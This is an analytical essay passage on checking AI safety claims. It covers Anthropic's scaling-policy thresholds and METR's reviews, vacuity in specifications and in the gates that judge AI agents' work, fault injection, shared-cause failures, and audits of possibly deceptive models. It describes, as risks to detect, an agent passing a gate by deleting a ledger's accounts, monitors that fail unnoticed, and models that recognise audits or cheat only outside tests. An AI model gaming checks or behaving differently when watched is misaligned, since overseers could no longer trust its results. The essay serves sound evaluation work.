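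Letting expectations count makes the threshold more useful. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over, so a rule based on scores alone would trigger late. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic hasn't explained which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

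Once the threshold is crossed, the guarantee depends on the second branch, which contains more plans than restrictions. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with external review. The policy also lists more demanding measures, but as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

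The change was deliberate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the third version of the policy for abandoning the company's commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that fixes its thresholds years in advance may pick a harmless capability or miss a dangerous one. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, and expects them to take precautions against an obvious danger even when no threshold requires it. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold, because that is when a company has most reason to find excuses.

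Trusting the company more does not strengthen the logic of the promise, which was meant to bind the company when trust in it is low. If the company can move the threshold, it can keep the promise by staying below the threshold, applying the safeguards, or changing the wording, but only the safeguards protect anyone from a dangerous model.

Safeguards can also lapse unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons, a filter that screens what a model is asked and what it produces. The company had overlooked the gap at the time and later changed its rating of the risk from these weapons. During those months, checking whether Anthropic had adopted the safeguard would have been more reassuring than checking whether it was working.

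### What an outside reader can check

Readers of the public version of the August report can see which claims depend on Claim 1, and they can compare the ratings with February's and the monitoring claims with incidents that came to light later. This is enough to find the gap in Claim 6. But readers can't confirm that the tests of covert capabilities were hard enough, that the monitors catch what Anthropic believes they catch, or that the forecasts about future models are reasonable.

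METR's reviews fill in some of this, but METR has had different access each time:

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some further private material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
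| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact anything in it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight, so it is best read as an informed opinion of Anthropic's argument, not as an inspection of the company.

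The November work went much further, but readers can see less of what it found. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate safety reason, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help others do so. But withholding that information also helps Anthropic against its competitors, and readers cannot tell how much of the redaction each motive explains.

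METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which gives readers some idea of which way the missing evidence points. In October, examples withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR thought the public version understated how much research had accelerated. The private evidence was less reassuring both times. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but it would be unwise to assume that the redacted parts of such a report are as favourable as the rest.

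Even a complete report might be hard to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. For example, no particular observation would show that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is false. Cotra, who works with METR, would rather have outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work.

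Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems from 15 October 2026 almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses. The added access should make it easier for METR to find out whether the monitors work, though other readers will still depend on how much of the evidence Anthropic lets METR publish.

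## How to test which branch holds

METR and Anthropic both concluded that the models of July 2026 posed little risk, but they disagreed about which argument supported that conclusion. A tester can likewise investigate which branch of any either-or claim holds, usually starting with the check that takes the least effort.

Take a delivery robot whose maker claims that every run ends in a delivery or a safe stop. In 3,000 test runs, the robot made 2,970 deliveries, stopped safely 30 times and hurt nobody.

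### Remove one branch and check again

The check that takes the least effort comes from model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of a system can reach. The program either proves that a specification holds or finds a counterexample. Most tools give no further information after a successful proof, so a specification can hold for a useless reason without anyone noticing. For example, "Every request is eventually granted" holds in any system that never receives a request. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and the robot with the dead battery is another case of it.

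In the 1990s, Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously the first time they checked a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment, as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) recounts. The problem may be less serious elsewhere, since *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) mentions studies in which engineers didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem.

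To test for vacuity, one replaces part of the specification with whatever makes it hardest to satisfy, then runs the check again. If the harder version also holds, that part made no difference. Written with an "or", the example becomes "At every moment, there is no request, or a grant follows." It has two parts to test:

| Part replaced with "false" | What remains | What it means if this also holds |
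|---|---|---|
| "a grant follows" | There is never a request | The system never has to grant anything |
| "there is no request" | At every moment, a grant follows | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

A door that unlocks itself every minute would pass the second test because it grants every request to unlock, but it would not keep a bank secure.

Kupferman and Vardi developed a general method of this kind in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Each replacement requires one more run of the model checker. The tester should replace only one occurrence of a phrase at a time. For example, "Either the robot always finishes or it never finishes" is false of a robot that sometimes finishes. If the tester replaces "finishes" with "true" in both places, the resulting statement is true of every robot, and the tester could wrongly conclude that finishing doesn't matter.

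Some specifications hold whatever the system does. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos asked people who knew this kind of logic to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed go above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. One person wrote "if" instead of "and", so the formula required only that at some time, if the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every car satisfies that formula, even a parked one.

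The same check works on test records. Deleting "or a safe stop" from the claim about the delivery robot means that 30 of the 3,000 runs no longer satisfy it, so that branch mattered. If all 3,000 runs had ended in a delivery, deleting the branch would change nothing, and the record would contain no evidence about stopping. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, call this weak vacuity, because the cause may be the choice of tests. In strong vacuity, the cause is the system itself, such as a robot with no working brake. Weak vacuity is therefore a reason to run more tests or re-examine the robot.

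Sometimes both branches are true at once. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman measure each branch's responsibility for the claim by counting how many other things would have to change before the claim depended on that branch. Suppose a company claims that its model can't cause a certain harm or that its safeguards would prevent it. If both are true, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because one would have to fail before the other became essential. If only the inability is true, it has a responsibility of 1 and is a single point of failure. METR saw Anthropic's August report as roughly this second case.

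### Checks that an empty file can pass

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, looked for vacuous checks in software they had written and released. In their system, an AI agent does a task and a separate program, called a gate, decides whether the agent has finished. A gate is vacuous if it passes when the work is missing.

One task was to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. Its instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It recognised citations by the names of the law reports in a reference file, so it never checked invented cases from reports not in the file.

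Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such defects in a catalogue of 69 tasks, all in code that had passed review. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but their own figures are more mixed. In 20 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 it rejected the work but recorded the rejection as a malfunction of the gate, and in two it rejected good work.

They measured the gates by damaging finished work on purpose, with methods chosen without reference to the gates' code. After repairing the gates, they repeated the test with the same kinds of damage. They then left the gates alone and tried new kinds:

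| Damage | Bad work accepted | Rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds that had guided the repairs | 0 of 209 | 0% | At most 1.8% |
| New kinds | 14 of 60 | 23.3% | 14.4% to 35.4% |

Most of the old damage had emptied a file or replaced everything in it with blanks or filler. The new damage kept the structure but removed the content, leaving, for example, a contract with all its headings and no clauses. Three gates for legal documents accepted work like this, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had fixed the same fault in a similar gate for instruction manuals. The first result shows only that the gates could now catch the old kinds of damage. The 23.3% applies to these gates and this damage, so other developers would have to measure their own rates.

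The measurement also needed checking by hand. At first the gates seemed to have wrongly accepted 21 of 67 damaged files, but seven of those acceptances were correct. One task was to write tests without fixed pauses, and deleting the contents of the tests met that requirement by removing the pauses.

The usual remedy is to make the gate check that the work exists and that there is enough of it. The ledger gate now confirms that all the original transactions are still there. A gate with too high a minimum would reject good work, so a tester has to measure how often the gate rejects good work as well as how often it accepts bad work.

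A quick way to find vacuous tests is to switch off the component they cover and run them again. When Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their own test suite, three security tests still passed. One checked that no tool accepted a file path, and it passed because there were no tools left.

### Force the fallback

Once both branches appear in the record, the next step is to measure the evidence for each. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no harm occurs in n runs, the upper limit on p is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. For the delivery robot, after 3,000 runs without harm, the upper limit is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

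The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. The robot stopped only 30 times, so the upper limit on the share of stops that cause harm is about 3/30, or 10%. As long as the robot stops in 1% of runs, even a 10% failure rate would cause harm in only 0.1% of runs. But if fog made it stop in half of its runs, the test record would not rule out harm in 5% of runs.

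At the robot's usual stopping rate, observing 3,000 stops would take 300,000 runs. Fault injection is much quicker. The tester covers the camera, cuts the network connection or crashes the planning software during a delivery, then records what the robot does. If 3,000 forced stops cause no harm, the upper limit on the fallback's own failure rate is about 0.1%. If one causes harm, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

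These figures apply to the mix of faults in the test as a whole. With 100 kinds of fault and 30 trials of each, the limit for any one kind is still about 10%. Stopping safely in an empty corridor is also little evidence that stopping on a level crossing is safe. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends being able to choose a stricter confidence level. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.6, so 3,000 harmless stops give a limit of about 0.15%.

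A finding of "no harm" also requires that somebody would have noticed any harm. When a study reports that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to find out how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the robot's testers would notice only half of all injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 0.2% after 3,000 stops with no recorded injury.

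Forcing a fault on a real system can be dangerous, so testers often use a simulation or a stand-in. The stand-in has to fail where the real system would. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a test for an installation program that used a fake system which accepted every installation, so the test never revealed that many real systems refused the kind the program attempted. When they rewrote the test to cover how the program chose where to install, the old program failed five of the seven cases.

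A fallback can also start for the wrong reason. In one task, an agent never ran because a missing setting made its program exit immediately. The log still recorded that the agent had used all its attempts without success, and the system stopped as designed. The stop was safe, but it did not show what would happen after a real attempt. The tester should confirm that the system tried the task, that the intended fault occurred and that the fallback responded to it. Each trial also needs a time limit, because a system that hangs may have neither succeeded nor stopped safely.

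For language models, the fault can be a fact missing from a question or a shutdown request in the middle of a task, as in the experiments on abstention and shutdown. A tester who used only ordinary conversations might wait a long time to see either.

### Find failures that nobody has noticed

A fallback that worked last month may not work today. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, deals with this by classifying hardware failures in two ways. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, explains that a failure is dangerous if it leaves a protective device unable to do its job, and safe if it doesn't. A failure is detected if the device's automatic self-test finds it, and undetected otherwise. For the delivery robot's emergency brake, the four combinations might look like this:

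| | Detected by the self-test | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The brake can't work, and an alarm reports it | The brake can't work, and nobody knows |
| Safe | A warning light fails, and an alarm reports it | A faulty sensor applies the brake for no reason |

"Safe" here describes only the brake. A brake that comes on for no reason could still cause an accident on a busy road, and it raises the fallback rate. A dangerous failure harms nobody until the robot needs to brake. Undetected dangerous failures matter most because they can last until the next full test or the next emergency.

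Suppose the brake has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours on average, and an engineer tests it fully once a year. Just after a test, the chance that it is out of order is zero. After a year, or 8,760 hours, it has risen to about 0.88%. It rises almost steadily, so the average is half of that:

average chance of being unready = failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.44%.

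If the robot needs its emergency brake once every ten years, the brake would be out of order when needed about once in 2,300 years. Testing every month would reduce the average chance that the brake is out of order to about 0.04%. If a self-test detected the same failures immediately and repairs took eight hours, the chance would be 0.0008%.

The standard sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels. For equipment that people rarely need, level 2 requires an average between 0.1% and 1%, and level 3 between 0.01% and 0.1%. Testing the brake monthly instead of yearly would therefore move it from the level 2 range to the level 3 range, though the standard has other requirements.

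This arithmetic assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls that assumption overly optimistic for many applications, partly because deliberately disturbing an industrial process is often impractical or dangerous. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives illustrative figures for a valve that is fully tested only every four years. The average chance that the valve won't work is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a little over half of the failures, lowers this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests couldn't lower it below 1.4%, because the remaining failures go unnoticed for up to four years.

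A developer could make the same mistake with an AI monitor by testing it every day on the same known attacks. The monitor would reliably catch those, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from attacks the developer never tries.

The formula doesn't transfer directly to AI. As Vatn notes, the standard puts numbers only on random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. A design mistake in a program is present in every copy and can cause a failure whenever the relevant situation arises, rather than at a steady rate per hour. Nobody has a well-tested failure rate for a language model. Even for conventional equipment, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) warns that uncritical calculations can produce very good but highly unrealistic figures. The fourfold classification is therefore more useful than the formula for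 an AI system. It draws attention to monitors that have stopped working without anyone noticing, such as the classifier behind Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

### Look for shared causes

Makers who don't trust one safeguard often add another. Suppose the robot's software fails to avoid a person in 1% of dangerous situations, and a separate emergency brake also fails in 1% of them. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of dangerous situations.

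Now suppose the software and the brake depend on the same camera, and a tenth of the software's failures happen because the camera is dirty, which also disables the brake. If the software fails 1% of the time, a dirty camera makes both fail 0.1% of the time. In the other 0.9%, the brake still fails 1% of the time, which adds 0.009%. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the 0.01% for independent safeguards.

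| Emergency brake | Fails by itself | Software failures that also disable it | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | 1% | None | 0.01% |
| Same camera | 1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| Same camera, better brake | 0.1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Separate sensor, worse brake | 5% | None | 0.05% |

Making the brake ten times more reliable hardly helps while it shares the camera, and a less reliable brake with its own sensor gives better protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that a safety technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques may deserve research priority over one that fails less often but in the same situations as the others.

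Shared failures can account for most of a system's chance of failing even when they are a small minority of component failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's training presentation, works through an example of a system that closes valves when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The system needs two of its three sensors and one of its two valves to work. The calculation assumes that 10% of sensor and valve failures have a shared cause. With the presentation's formulas and failure rates, those shared failures account for about 90% of the system's chance of not working, because independent failures rarely coincide.

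Even physically unrelated parts are more likely to be out of order at the same time if they are tested on the same schedule. Suppose two of the brakes from the earlier example are each tested yearly and have an average 0.44% chance of being out of order. Multiplying these chances gives a 0.0019% chance that both are out of order. If an engineer tests them on the same day, the correct figure is 0.0026%, because both are most likely to be out of order just before the test. Testing one six months after the other reduces this to 0.0016%. Two AI monitors updated on the same day might have a similar problem, since new attacks would have had the same time to appear.

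To find shared causes, the tester has to examine the second safeguard in the cases where the first one failed. In 10,000 dangerous situations, the robot's software fails about 100 times. If the brake uses the same camera as the software, it will fail in about 11 of those 100 cases. Testing the brake on all 10,000 situations would not reveal this connection, because its overall failure rate would be only about 1.1%. Even if the brake works in all 100 cases, the rule of three limits its failure rate there only to about 3%, and the combined rate to about 0.03%, which is three times the result of multiplying the two safeguards' separate failure rates.

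Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass two gates instead of one can't raise the rate of accepting bad work, however closely the gates' errors are related. Adding a language model as an extra gate therefore can't make this rate worse, but it may not reduce it either, and it can raise the rate of rejecting good work.

A single cause can trigger the fallback in many copies of a system at once, as when a power cut left Waymo cars waiting for help. A tester should therefore also trigger the same fault in many robots simultaneously and check whether there are enough people to help them and enough safe places for them all.

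### Interpret a clean audit

A model that passes an audit may still be bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 10% were bad and the test caught 80% of those, but it never flagged a harmless model. A real audit will flag some harmless models. If it flags 5% of them, it passes the other 855 along with the 20 bad models it misses, so a model that passes has a 20/875 chance of being bad, or about 2.3%. The audit flags 80 bad models and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 80/125 chance of being bad, or 64%, which is a reason to investigate it but not proof that it is bad.

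The risk after a clean audit depends heavily on the 10% share of bad models and the 80% detection rate, and both are hard to know. If half of all such models were bad, the risk would be about 17%. The detection rate usually comes from tests on models with planted flaws, of which there may be few. If an audit catches 16 out of 20, the true detection rate could be as low as 56%. With 10% of models bad, the risk after a clean audit would then be about 5%, even if the model's real flaw were as easy to find as the planted ones.

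The calculation also assumes that a bad model behaves the same in the audit as elsewhere. If some bad models can detect the audit and behave perfectly during it, the audit will flag them only 5% of the time, the same rate as for harmless models. It will still catch 80% of the other bad models.

| Bad models that recognise the audit | Bad models that the audit catches | Risk after a clean result |
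|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.3% |
| Half | 42.5% | 6.3% |
| Three-quarters | 23.75% | 8.2% |
| All | 5% | 10% |

In the last row, a clean result provides no information, because a bad model is as likely to pass as a harmless one.

Repeating the audit may not help. If each audit misses bad models independently, two clean results reduce the risk from 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if the 20 bad models that passed the first time did so because they recognise this kind of test, they will pass again, and the risk will still be about 2.4%. The two audits would then share a cause of failure, as the robot's safeguards shared a camera. A different method, such as examining the model's internal activity, would be more useful if a model can't also defeat it by recognising the test.

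The tester can look directly for a difference in behaviour by giving the model similar tasks in an obvious test and in ordinary work. Suppose it cheats in none of 3,000 test tasks but in 12 of 3,000 ordinary ones. If it were equally likely to cheat in both settings, the chance that all 12 cases fell in ordinary work would be 1 in 4,096. That would be strong evidence that the audit's result doesn't apply to ordinary use. The comparison should use misbehaviour that does little damage, since some of it will happen in real work.

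If the model cheats in neither setting, the rule of three puts its rate of cheating in ordinary work below about 0.1%, assuming the monitors would have noticed any cheating. That limit applies only to the kinds of work in the sample. A model waiting for a rare opportunity could pass in both settings.
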